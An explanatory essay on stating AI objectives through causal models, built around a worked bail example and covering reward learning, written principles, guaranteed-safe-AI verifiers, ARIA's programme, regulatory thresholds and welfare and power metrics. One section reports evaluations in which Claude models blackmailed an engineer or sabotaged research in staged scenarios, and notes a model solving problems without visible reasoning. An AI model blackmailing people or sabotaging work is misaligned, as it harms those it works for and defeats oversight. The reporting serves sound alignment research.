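# Using causal models of social systems to state the objectives of AI systems

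## Causal models and the questions they answer

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another, detailed enough to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to study drugs, taxes and school programmes. Some researchers now propose using them to state the objectives of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI system that advises a court, prices loans or ranks posts on a social media platform acts on a social system, meaning people and institutions whose choices affect one another. Its designers have to specify what it should aim for and what harm it should avoid. One way is to name a quantity in a causal model of the people concerned, such as the effect of a policy on welfare or the chance that someone ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing.

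Causal models can state exactly how an effect on average welfare differs from the chance of ending up worse off. The effect on average welfare is a difference between group averages, which a well-run experiment can estimate. To define the chance of ending up worse off, we have to compare each person's outcome with the one the same person would have had in a course of events that never happened.

### Equations and interventions

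The standard formal object is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- a set of variables V₁, …, Vₙ;
- a set of background factors U, which stand for whatever influences the variables from outside the model;
- one equation per variable, Vᵢ = fᵢ(parentsᵢ, Uᵢ), which computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents") and its background factors;
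- a probability distribution over the background factors.

The background factors are the only source of chance in the model. Once they are fixed, the equations determine everything else. A causal graph represents the same model but leaves out the form of the equations. An arrow runs from each parent to the variable it helps to determine.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations and the background distribution unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is the sum of the rolls and Y their difference. Someone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show a one. If the scorekeeper instead writes down "2" as the sum regardless of the roll, the probability that the difference is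 0 stays at 1/6. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6.

An intervention can also set a variable by a rule, such as "give the drug to patients over sixty", instead of fixing it at a constant value. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat a learning system's behaviour as an intervention of this kind, in which the system's policy replaces the equation by which a doctor or manager used to choose. They also point out that whether something is a variable or a background factor depends on the observer. For example, a patient's DNA is a background factor for a physician who cannot test it but an ordinary variable for one who can.

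### Forty-two arrestees

A judge at a pretrial hearing must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention until trial. Let Y be 1 if the arrestee avoids rearrest before the trial and 0 if not. Each arrestee then has two potential outcomes, Y(release) and Y(bail), which are the values Y would take for that same person under each decision. In a structural causal model, each potential outcome is the value of Y that solves the equations when the decision is set by intervention and the person's background factors are left unchanged.

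According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*, the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to non-experimental data in 1974. The judge can make only one decision at a given hearing, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

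The example's numbers come from Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They assume that 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail, and, following an earlier paper, that the two potential outcomes are statistically independent. With a group of 42, the resulting fractions give whole numbers of people. The division by age in the last two columns is an invented addition that shows how court records can mislead.

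| Avoids rearrest | Y(release) | Y(bail) | Arrestees | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Only under bail | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Only if released | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Under neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of the table is a response type, a group of people who have the same set of potential outcomes. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, gives epidemiologists' names for the four types. With bail as the exposure and rearrest as the outcome, the 30 people in the first row are "immune" and the one in the last row is "doomed". The six whose rearrest bail prevents are "preventive", and the five whose rearrest it causes are "causal".

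If the judge releases everyone, 30 + 5 = 35 of the 42 avoid rearrest. If everyone gets bail, 30 + 6 = 36 do. The totals differ by only one person, but the choice of policy changes the outcome for eleven people, of whom six do better under bail and five do worse. People disagree about which policy a judge should prefer given these effects.

The four-way split is an assumption that does not follow from the two success rates. In another group, 35 people might avoid rearrest either way, one only under bail, none only if released, and six in neither case. The rates are again 35 and 36 of 42, but in this group bail makes nobody's outcome worse. Even an experiment that measured both rates exactly could not distinguish the two groups.

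### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Associational questions, the first kind, are about which things tend to occur together in the world as it is. Suppose the judge sets bail for every arrestee under 25 and releases the rest. The court's records will then contain 14 people under bail, of whom 9 (64%) avoided rearrest, and 28 people on release, of whom 26 (93%) did. Bail did not cause the lower rate, since 9 of the 14 younger arrestees would avoid rearrest under either decision. The rate is lower because the rule puts all the younger arrestees under bail, and they are rearrested more often whatever the judge does.

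Interventional questions are about what would follow from an action. Here, the success rates already computed are 35 of 42 under do(release) and 36 of 42 under do(bail). The same table gives the result of any rule based on age. Reversing the judge's practice, so that young arrestees are released and older ones get bail, would yield 9 + 27 = 36 successes, the same number as bail for everyone, with 14 fewer people under bail.

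An association and a causal effect can have opposite signs. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Resistant patients usually show a symptom, and physicians prescribe the drug when they see it. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. Survival is higher among those who take it because physicians mostly prescribe it to patients who are likely to live.

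Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues use a coin flip to distinguish them from interventional questions. Someone who would win $10,000 for calling the flip correctly says "heads" and loses. As policies, saying "heads" and saying "tails" are equally good, so the interventional effect of one over the other is zero. But on this flip the coin landed tails, so saying "tails" would have won the $10,000.

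Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in almost every structural causal model, no amount of observational data can determine the effects of actions on its own, and no amount of experimental data can determine every counterfactual. Determining these also requires assumptions about the mechanism.

### A counterfactual for one person

Given a full model, the calculation takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the court released all 42 arrestees, and one man, whose age is not on file, was rearrested and is still in custody. Would he have avoided rearrest under bail?

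Abduction uses the evidence to infer the background factors. The man's outcome on release was 0, which rules out the first and third rows of the table. He is either one of the six who avoid rearrest only under bail or the one who avoids it under neither decision, with probabilities 6/7 and 1/7. The action step replaces the court's decision with bail and keeps the inferred background factors. The prediction step solves the equations again. Under bail, the six avoid rearrest and the one does not, so there is a 6/7 chance that bail would have prevented the man's rearrest.

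More evidence changes the answer. If the file shows that he is under 25, the chance rises to 100%, because all five younger people who fail on release would succeed under bail. If he is 25 or older, it drops to 50%.

The figure of 6/7 is also the success rate of bail for the whole group, 36 of 42. This follows from the independence assumption, under which a person's failure on release carries no information about how the same person would fare under bail. That is a strong assumption to make about people. In the alternative group of 35, one, none and six, both success rates are unchanged, but the same man would have had only a 1/7 chance of succeeding on bail.

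This also happens when outcomes are not yes-or-no. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a medicine in which a patient, Alice, received dose 4 and scored 5 on a health scale. Two of the paper's models match everything the trial could measure at every dose. In one, people keep their rank when the dose goes from 4 to 6, and Alice would have scored about 6.9 at the higher dose. In the other, the ranks reverse, and she would have scored about 12.6. De Lara thinks an analyst can only choose between such models, since there is nothing to estimate. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a counterfactual value depends on the causal graph as well as the equations.

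### Confounding, identification and interference

Confounding occurs when a common cause of an action and an outcome makes their association differ from the action's effect. Age is such a cause in the judge's records. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, describe confounding as a mixing of the effect under study with differences that existed beforehand. They also caution that random assignment can leave such differences by chance. For example, one group could end up with more young people than the other. Large imbalances become improbable as the groups grow, but they remain possible.

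A quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions fix a single value for it. Under the judge's strict age rule, the success rate if everyone got bail is not identified, even with ages on record, because no older arrestee ever gets bail. If the judge instead sometimes departs from the rule at random in both age groups, the court can weight the success rate under bail in each age group by the group's size: (14/42)(9/14) + (28/42)(27/28) = 36/42. With enough cases, this calculation gives the right answer, provided that age was the only common cause of the bail decision and the outcome.

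Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Wang and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of the vaccinated. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) uses advertisements for designer clothes, whose effect can spread from the targeted teenagers to their friends. Writing an outcome as Y(bail) assumes that there is no interference. If detaining one arrestee changes what his friends do, each outcome depends on all 42 decisions, which can be combined in about 4.4 trillion ways.

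### When the parts are people

The calculations so far replaced the equation for the decision and kept the equation for the outcome. This assumes that replacing the first equation leaves the second unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail. For example, treatment may change how a patient behaves or reports symptoms in ways that the model leaves out. Such changes are normal in social systems, because people notice a policy and respond to it.

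Machine-learning researchers study one version of the problem as performative prediction, in which a predictive model alters the population it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include borrowers who change their payment patterns to suit a bank's credit model and a navigation app that sends so many concertgoers down the fastest road that it becomes slower than the alternatives. Sometimes the prediction is meant to change the outcome. School districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them, and when the help works, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

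Kehrenberg and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once an institution deploys a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is an interventional distribution, with deployment as the action. They distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower error on the data that the first model's deployment produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. Repeated retraining often finds a stable model. Finding an optimal one is usually much harder, because it requires knowing how people would react to models that nobody has deployed.

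One remedy is to give people's reactions their own variables and equations, with the policy as one of the inputs. The modeller must then specify whether people know about an intervention. For example, a court that quietly changes its bail rule for a month is making a different intervention from a court that announces the change in advance.

A separate difficulty is that researchers have to construct variables such as trust, hostility and welfare, usually by adding up answers to several questions, because no instrument measures them directly. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) examines an index of social integration that sums four items: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. Among 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study, the quarter with the highest scores developed coronary heart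 disease at 0.79 times the rate of the lowest quarter. When the items were analysed separately, the association came from religious attendance, with a ratio of 0.82 for going more than once a week, while the other three items had ratios close to 1. VanderWeele allows that confounding may account for some of this, but the figures make it doubtful that social integration has one well-defined effect on the heart.

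"Set social integration to high" is therefore not yet an intervention, since there are many ways to raise the score and they may have different results. VanderWeele shows that, if the analyst has dealt with confounding, the usual estimate compares two groups in an imaginary trial, where each person receives a combination of items drawn at random from the combinations that people with their group's score already have. This helps somewhat in describing a population, but it is less useful to an AI system looking for the easiest way to raise the score, because the system could settle on a combination that is rare today and benefits no one.

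Constructed measures are easier to interpret as outcomes. VanderWeele argues that if the people using a life-satisfaction scale value its items equally, they can reasonably average the items and ask how a policy changes the average. A welfare index can serve as an objective in the same way, but choosing its weights is a value judgement that someone has to make before the causal analysis begins.

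## Reward signals, written rules and causal quantities compared

Someone who has chosen a welfare index still has to get an AI system to act on it. Developers mostly train AI systems either on a reward learned from human feedback or to follow rules written in ordinary language. A third, much rarer option is to use a quantity defined over a causal model. The table shows what the designers of a system that advises the judge on bail might supply under each approach.

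| Approach | What the designers supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Thousands of cases in which people picked the better of two recommendations | Why people preferred it, and what later happened to the arrestee |
| Written rule | "Recommend bail only where it does more good than harm" | What counts as harm, and compared with what |
| Causal quantity | "At most 5% of arrestees are rearrested who would have avoided it on release" | Whether the causal model is right, and why rearrest is the outcome to count |

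### Rewards learned from choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses from a model, and developers fit a function r whose scores predict which one people will choose. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that someone prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If people choose A three times out of four, r(A) is higher than r(B) by about 1.1. Developers then train the model to give high-scoring responses.

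A preference model's score reflects which response people chose but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider this the basic weakness of preference models. A person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. The problem grows as the signal passes through institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

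Economists have tried to repair preference models by excluding choices made under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that preference theory provides no way to decide. A causal model could represent addictive design and personal interest as separate causes of the same scrolling, and an experiment that switched off autoplay might show how much each contributes. But the model would not settle which cause a designer should respect.

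Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. They started from four well-known papers, three of them about learning from human feedback or preferences, and selected highly cited work from 2016 to 2024 that cites those papers. The sample therefore leans towards preference methods and predates the recent turn to written principles.

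The company could instead reward its system for results, with one point for each arrestee who avoids rearrest. This is a factual objective, which depends only on the action taken and its outcome. The average number of points under each policy is an interventional objective, because it depends on the distribution of outcomes that the policy would produce. By this measure, bail for everyone (36 points) is better than release for everyone (35). But under bail for everyone, six people are rearrested and score zero, although five of them would have avoided rearrest if released. To distinguish those five from the sixth, the company needs a counterfactual objective, which compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to them under another action.

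*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward functions typically cannot express such counterfactual queries. Designers could feed an estimate of Y(release) into the reward, but they would need a causal model to get the estimate. The paper adds that even unlimited data from most sources would not single out one reward function. The inferred reward function also depends heavily on what the designers assume about how people choose, such as how often they choose by mistake.

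### Rules in ordinary language

Written rules can include the reasons that a list of preferences omits. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and object that plain text does not define how its terms relate to one another. In their example, a student asks an AI system instructed to "be helpful to users" for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction is consistent with giving the answers, which helps the student pass; with refusing, which helps the student learn; and with explaining the concepts, which does some of both.

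Written rules are likely to cause practical problems. When a system recommends something harmful, its developers cannot easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined the two badly. If they add "but be safe", the system may start refusing all medical advice. When a company collects principles from the public, some people also contribute slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered view about child welfare or only loyalty to a political side.

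The exam case is hypothetical. It shows that the instruction is ambiguous, but not how often current models handle the ambiguity badly. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpreting their texts.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a remedy much broader than causal modelling. The term covers any structured representation that separates values from passing wants and records how values support one another. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, interviews people about a hard decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what people think one should attend to when choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than their position on abortion. The method uses no structural equations. Edelman and colleagues describe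 the field as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Such a model could identify which outcome a user cares about, which a causal model could not do. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health and turns out to mean "vitality and joy", not the longest possible life. A causal model could only estimate the effect of the assistant's advice on either outcome.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

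Dalrymple and colleagues have worked out the most developed engineering proposal for objectives of the third kind. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

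For the bail adviser, the world model can be the table of 42 arrestees and the specification can be the 5% limit above. Setting bail for everyone yields 36 successes, but five people (12%) are rearrested who would have avoided it on release, so the verifier rejects the policy. Releasing arrestees under 25 and setting bail for the rest also yields 36 successes, but it releases all five people whom bail harms, so the verifier accepts it. A reward that counted successes would be the same for both policies.

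The verifier can do this without the full table, using only the success rates in each age group. One older arrestee is rearrested under bail, so the second rule can have harmed at most one person in 42, which is within the limit. If everyone gets bail, six people are rearrested, and the success rates are compatible with bail having harmed none of them or all six. The verifier therefore cannot certify that policy, and a cautious court would not use it.

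Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can satisfy its specification completely. A limit of 5% meets this condition, because once a system has reached it, further reductions do not satisfy the specification any better. The objective "as few rearrests as possible" could always be pursued further, perhaps by detaining more and more people. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a specification built on a convenient proxy for harm can still fail, since a system that optimises strongly will find the cases where the proxy does not match the harm.

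The paper arranges versions of each component on a scale from weaker to stronger. For specifications, level 0 means having none. At level 1, human judges rate the system by intuition, and at level 2, a black-box AI system interprets rules written in natural language. Formal specifications for limited properties start at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

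For social systems, the difficulty is mostly in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A court then would not have to predict exactly how arrestees would respond to a new bail rule. However, a wider set makes it harder for any policy to meet the specification, and if the set includes every possible reaction, perhaps none will.

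Critics might object that society is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be seriously dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument works for a system that does damage by planning well, but an AI system that advises on bail can do damage by misjudging people, and its existence doesn't show that anyone could model them accurately.

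### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build these tools is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a budget of £59 million. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann describes specifications that include counterfactual queries. Her example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

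This phrase has at least two readings, which can give opposite verdicts. Treat release as doing nothing and rearrest as the harmful outcome. One reading compares two probabilities:

P(rearrest | do(bail)) − P(rearrest | do(release)) = 6/42 − 7/42 = −1/42.

Bail for everyone lowers the rate of rearrest, so it satisfies any limit of zero or more. The other reading counts the people who are worse off than they would have been:

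P(rearrested under bail, but not if released) = 5/42.

On this reading, the same policy breaks a 5% limit. A randomised trial could measure the first quantity but not the second.

ARIA has changed course since it began the programme in 2024. It had planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a specification. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has progressed faster than expected. The agency cancelled an £18 million strand of machine-learning research and moved the money to tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he expected most of the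 abilities the strand was meant to develop would arrive soon anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

Cybersecurity now comes first, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is a far easier subject than a court because engineers can state exactly what it should let through. Of the possible applications Ammann lists, healthcare triage, epidemiology and macroeconomic modelling are the closest to a social system. She suggests that verification of scientific models with uncertain causal structure may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show only that a model's parts do not contradict one another, not that its predictions are true.

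ARIA also funds six teams that work on the social side. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, two of the lead contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, run a project called "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society". Other teams study AI that follows the law and ways to combine many people's preferences about safety. Ammann writes that if this work succeeds, the specifications will come close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

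### Causal terms in laws and company rules

Written rules already refer to causal quantities, usually without defining them. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The prohibited effect is a causal chain in which the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, the impairment causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

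The middle link is a counterfactual about particular people. If D is a person's decision, the article requires that D(technique) differ from D(otherwise). "Otherwise" could refer to the same system without the technique, to no AI system at all, or to the human salesperson whom the system replaced. A customer might have turned down a loan from an honest chatbot but accepted it from a pushy salesperson, so whether the requirement is met depends on which comparison is used. The article also requires that the technique change the decision by impairing the person's judgement, so a chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate information is outside the ban.

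OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold for biology and chemistry from the version of April 2025. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Let S be 1 if a novice succeeds in creating such a threat. The most natural formula is

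uplift = P(S = 1 | do(2021 tools and the model)) − P(S = 1 | do(2021 tools)),

and a model reaches the threshold when the uplift is large enough to be "meaningful". Despite the word "counterfactual", this is an interventional quantity. In principle, researchers could estimate it by giving the model to a random half of a group of novices. Whoever applies the threshold still has several choices to make:

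- **Who is a novice.** The framework includes anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could describe a first-year student or an experienced laboratory technician.
- **How to measure the uplift.** A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold as a ratio but only 0.4 percentage points as a difference. Among a million users, it would mean 4,000 more people who could succeed.
- **What stands in for success.** Nobody can ethically run the experiment to its end, so evaluators have to choose harmless tasks and assume that success at them predicts success at the real thing.
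- **How much time and money novices have.** A model that saves a month of reading matters less to someone with a year to spare.
- **What "enables" means.** It could refer to the uplift or to the share of novices who would succeed with the model and fail without it. The share is larger if the model also misleads some people who would have managed alone.

OpenAI did make its choice of baseline year explicit, and that choice greatly affects the measured uplift. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution uses a different baseline, since one of its considerations for risky requests is how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 6% with everything freely available today, and 7% if they also had a new model. The uplift is five percentage points against the first baseline and one against the second.

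The moving baseline is reasonable when a model answers a single request, since refusing to repeat what anyone can look up inconveniences the user and prevents little. It works less well as a rule for releasing models. If ten free models in a row each raise the success rate by one percentage point over what was available before, the rate rises from 2% to 12% without any single release appearing to matter much. Fixing the baseline at a particular year avoids this problem, but it can hold a company responsible for assistance that its competitors already give away.

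Some thresholds depend on what the model can do, regardless of what attackers could manage without it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains this as an ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being revised, so its wording may change.

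### Training models on written principles

Leaving choices open is sometimes reasonable, because a capable model can often infer from context what "meaningful" or "harm" should cover, much as a competent official does, whereas a formula covers only the outcomes its designers thought of. In practice, this depends on whether a model that has learned written principles will apply them in unfamiliar situations.

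In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) placed models in staged situations where an unethical act, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research, would serve the model's goal. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do so in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate dropped to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values.

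In a less similar set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. These examples worked just as well with far less data, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing the data was to have Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

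In these experiments, the principles carried over to situations unlike the training examples, which counts against the view that text is too loose to guide behaviour. The results also partly support Edelman and colleagues, who hold that a system needs the reasons behind a value to apply it in new cases. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and a model can recognise it without estimating what would otherwise have happened. The experiments did not test whether a model can judge how many arrestees a bail policy harms, or how much its own help adds to what a search engine already provides. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss.

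Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak result that Kutasov and colleagues got from examples of good conduct alone, and suggests that their better methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who want to know how a model understood a vague rule therefore learn less from reading what it writes.

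One way to combine the approaches is to have a capable model turn a vague rule into candidate formulas before anyone relies on it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different answers. The two readings of ARIA's do-nothing limit give different answers on bail for everyone, which makes five people worse off and six others better off. A court that saw this case would have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and could write its answer into the rule.

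## Welfare and human power as effects of an AI's policy

A limit on rearrests tells an AI system what to avoid. Designers who also want the system to do some good can give it an interventional objective, which scores each policy by the outcomes it would produce. Social welfare is the standard choice. If Yᵢ is the welfare of person i and π is a policy, the usual form is

W(π) = w₁ E[Y₁ | do(π)] + … + wₙ E[Yₙ | do(π)],

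where E stands for an expected value and the weights w determine how much each person counts. The causal model supplies the expected values. It does not supply the weights, or a reason to add the numbers up instead of combining them in some other way.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to choose a bus timetable, and its causal model predicts these welfare scores for three residents.

| Timetable | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Product | Lowest score |
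|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 216 | 3 |
| Local | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |

Express has the highest total, Mixed the highest product and Local the highest minimum. Changing the weights in a sum also changes which timetable ranks first. If Ana and Ben each have weight 1 and Cleo has weight w, Express ranks first when w is below 1.5, Mixed when w is between 1.5 and 2.5, and Local when w is above 2.5. People who agree on every number in the model can therefore still disagree about which timetable is best, and a more accurate model would not resolve their disagreement.

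When outcomes depend on chance, one must also decide whether to combine people's expected scores or to combine their actual scores in each possible outcome. Suppose the city tosses a coin to decide whether Ana gets 10 and Ben 0, or the reverse. Each has an expected score of 5, so combining expected scores gives the coin toss the same value as a policy that gives both of them 5 for certain. Taking the lowest score in each outcome gives 0 for the coin toss and 5 for the certain policy. Both calculations are interventional, because they use only the outcomes that occur together under a single policy.

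### Efficiency before fairness

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a procedure that spares a planner from setting the weights directly. The planner decides who receives a treatment, such as a place on a training course, and cares about two groups, such as women and men. The welfare that a policy produces for group s is

W_s(π) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) π(X, S) | S = s],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's potential outcomes with and without treatment, X is the person's characteristics, S is the group, and π(X, S) is the probability that the policy treats the person. The planner first discards every policy that some alternative could improve on for one group at no cost to the other. Among the remaining policies, which economists call Pareto efficient, the planner picks the least unfair.

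The order of the objectives matters. If unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average gains, treating nobody reduces it to zero, so a planner who put fairness first might leave every place empty. Suppose that 50 women and 50 men apply for 30 places, and that treatment is worth 0.4 to each woman and 0.2 to each man. Giving 10 places to women and 20 to men fills the course and also closes the gap, since both groups gain 0.08 on average.

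Viviano and Bradic tried the method on data from an entrepreneurship programme for North American undergraduates. The programme had 335 finalists, 26% of them women, and at most 150 places. The outcome was whether the student worked in the startup afterwards. In one version of the analysis, the policy with the highest total welfare gave estimated rates of 37.6% for women and 27.2% for men. A policy that had to ignore gender and help women at least as much as men gave 33.1% and 26.5%, so these fairness rules left both groups worse off. The efficient policy with the smallest gap between women's and men's chances of a place gave 43.3% and 20.8%.

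A planner who gave women's average welfare a weight of 0.92 and men's 0.08 would choose that last policy. Viviano and Bradic see it as an advantage that nobody has to justify such weights to the public. However, the choice of a fairness measure sets these weights indirectly, and the three measures they tried implied weights on women from 0.38 to 0.92. The 0.92 policy would also lead to about 11 fewer successes among the 335 finalists than the policy that maximises the total. A planner might reasonably want to see these figures before choosing a measure.

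### Power as the number of goals within reach

Someone has to measure welfare before a system can maximise it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest making people's power the objective instead, defined as their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system then does not need to know what anyone wants.

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Cleo is at work by nine. For each goal g, the system calculates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. It then computes

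X = Σ V(g)², and power = log₂ X.

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Two certain goals give X = 2, or one bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give X = 1, or zero bits. This measure of power is interventional, because the model sets the person's goal and the system's policy and then computes a probability, without comparing two outcomes for the same person.

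The world model includes people's limitations. It treats a person as acting partly from habit, which reflects social norms, and partly by choosing what seems likely to work, with a parameter β for how reliably they pick the best action. This affects what the system would do:

- **Menus.** With squared probabilities, the best number of options to offer is about e^β − 1, which is 6 when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. For a perfectly rational person, more options would always be better.
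- **Norms.** If people expect everyone to drive on the right, a system that drove on the left would cause collisions and leave people able to do less.
- **Confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, asking once for confirmation raises the chance of eventually doing the right thing from 90% to almost 99%.
- **Commitments.** The model assumes that people prepare for the worst action the system has not ruled out. The system can therefore increase their power by making binding promises about what each of its buttons does.

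Heitzig and Potham say they chose the assumption about commitments because of the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means that checking the model against human behaviour would not be enough to tell whether the model is good.

The system combines people's power into the reward −(1/X₁ + … + 1/Xₙ)^η, where each X is one person's power, measured here in options, and η is slightly above 1. If Ana and Ben have eight options each and Cleo has one, the sum in brackets is 1.25. If all three have four, it is 0.75, which gives a higher reward even though there are fewer options in total. Setting η above 1 also discourages the system from leaving people with very little power now to give them more later. The system adds up discounted rewards over time and chooses better actions more often, but not always the best-scoring one. Heitzig and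 Potham hope that this "soft" maximisation will limit the damage where their metric misses something important.

The formula was chosen partly to protect a person's last choice. Cutting someone from two options to one adds 1/2 to the sum, which the system tries to lower. A gain for one other person who already has two options can't offset that, but gains for two such people can. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have two options each, for a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. Leaving Cleo with one option and giving Ana and Ben five each lowers the sum to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the system would make that change.

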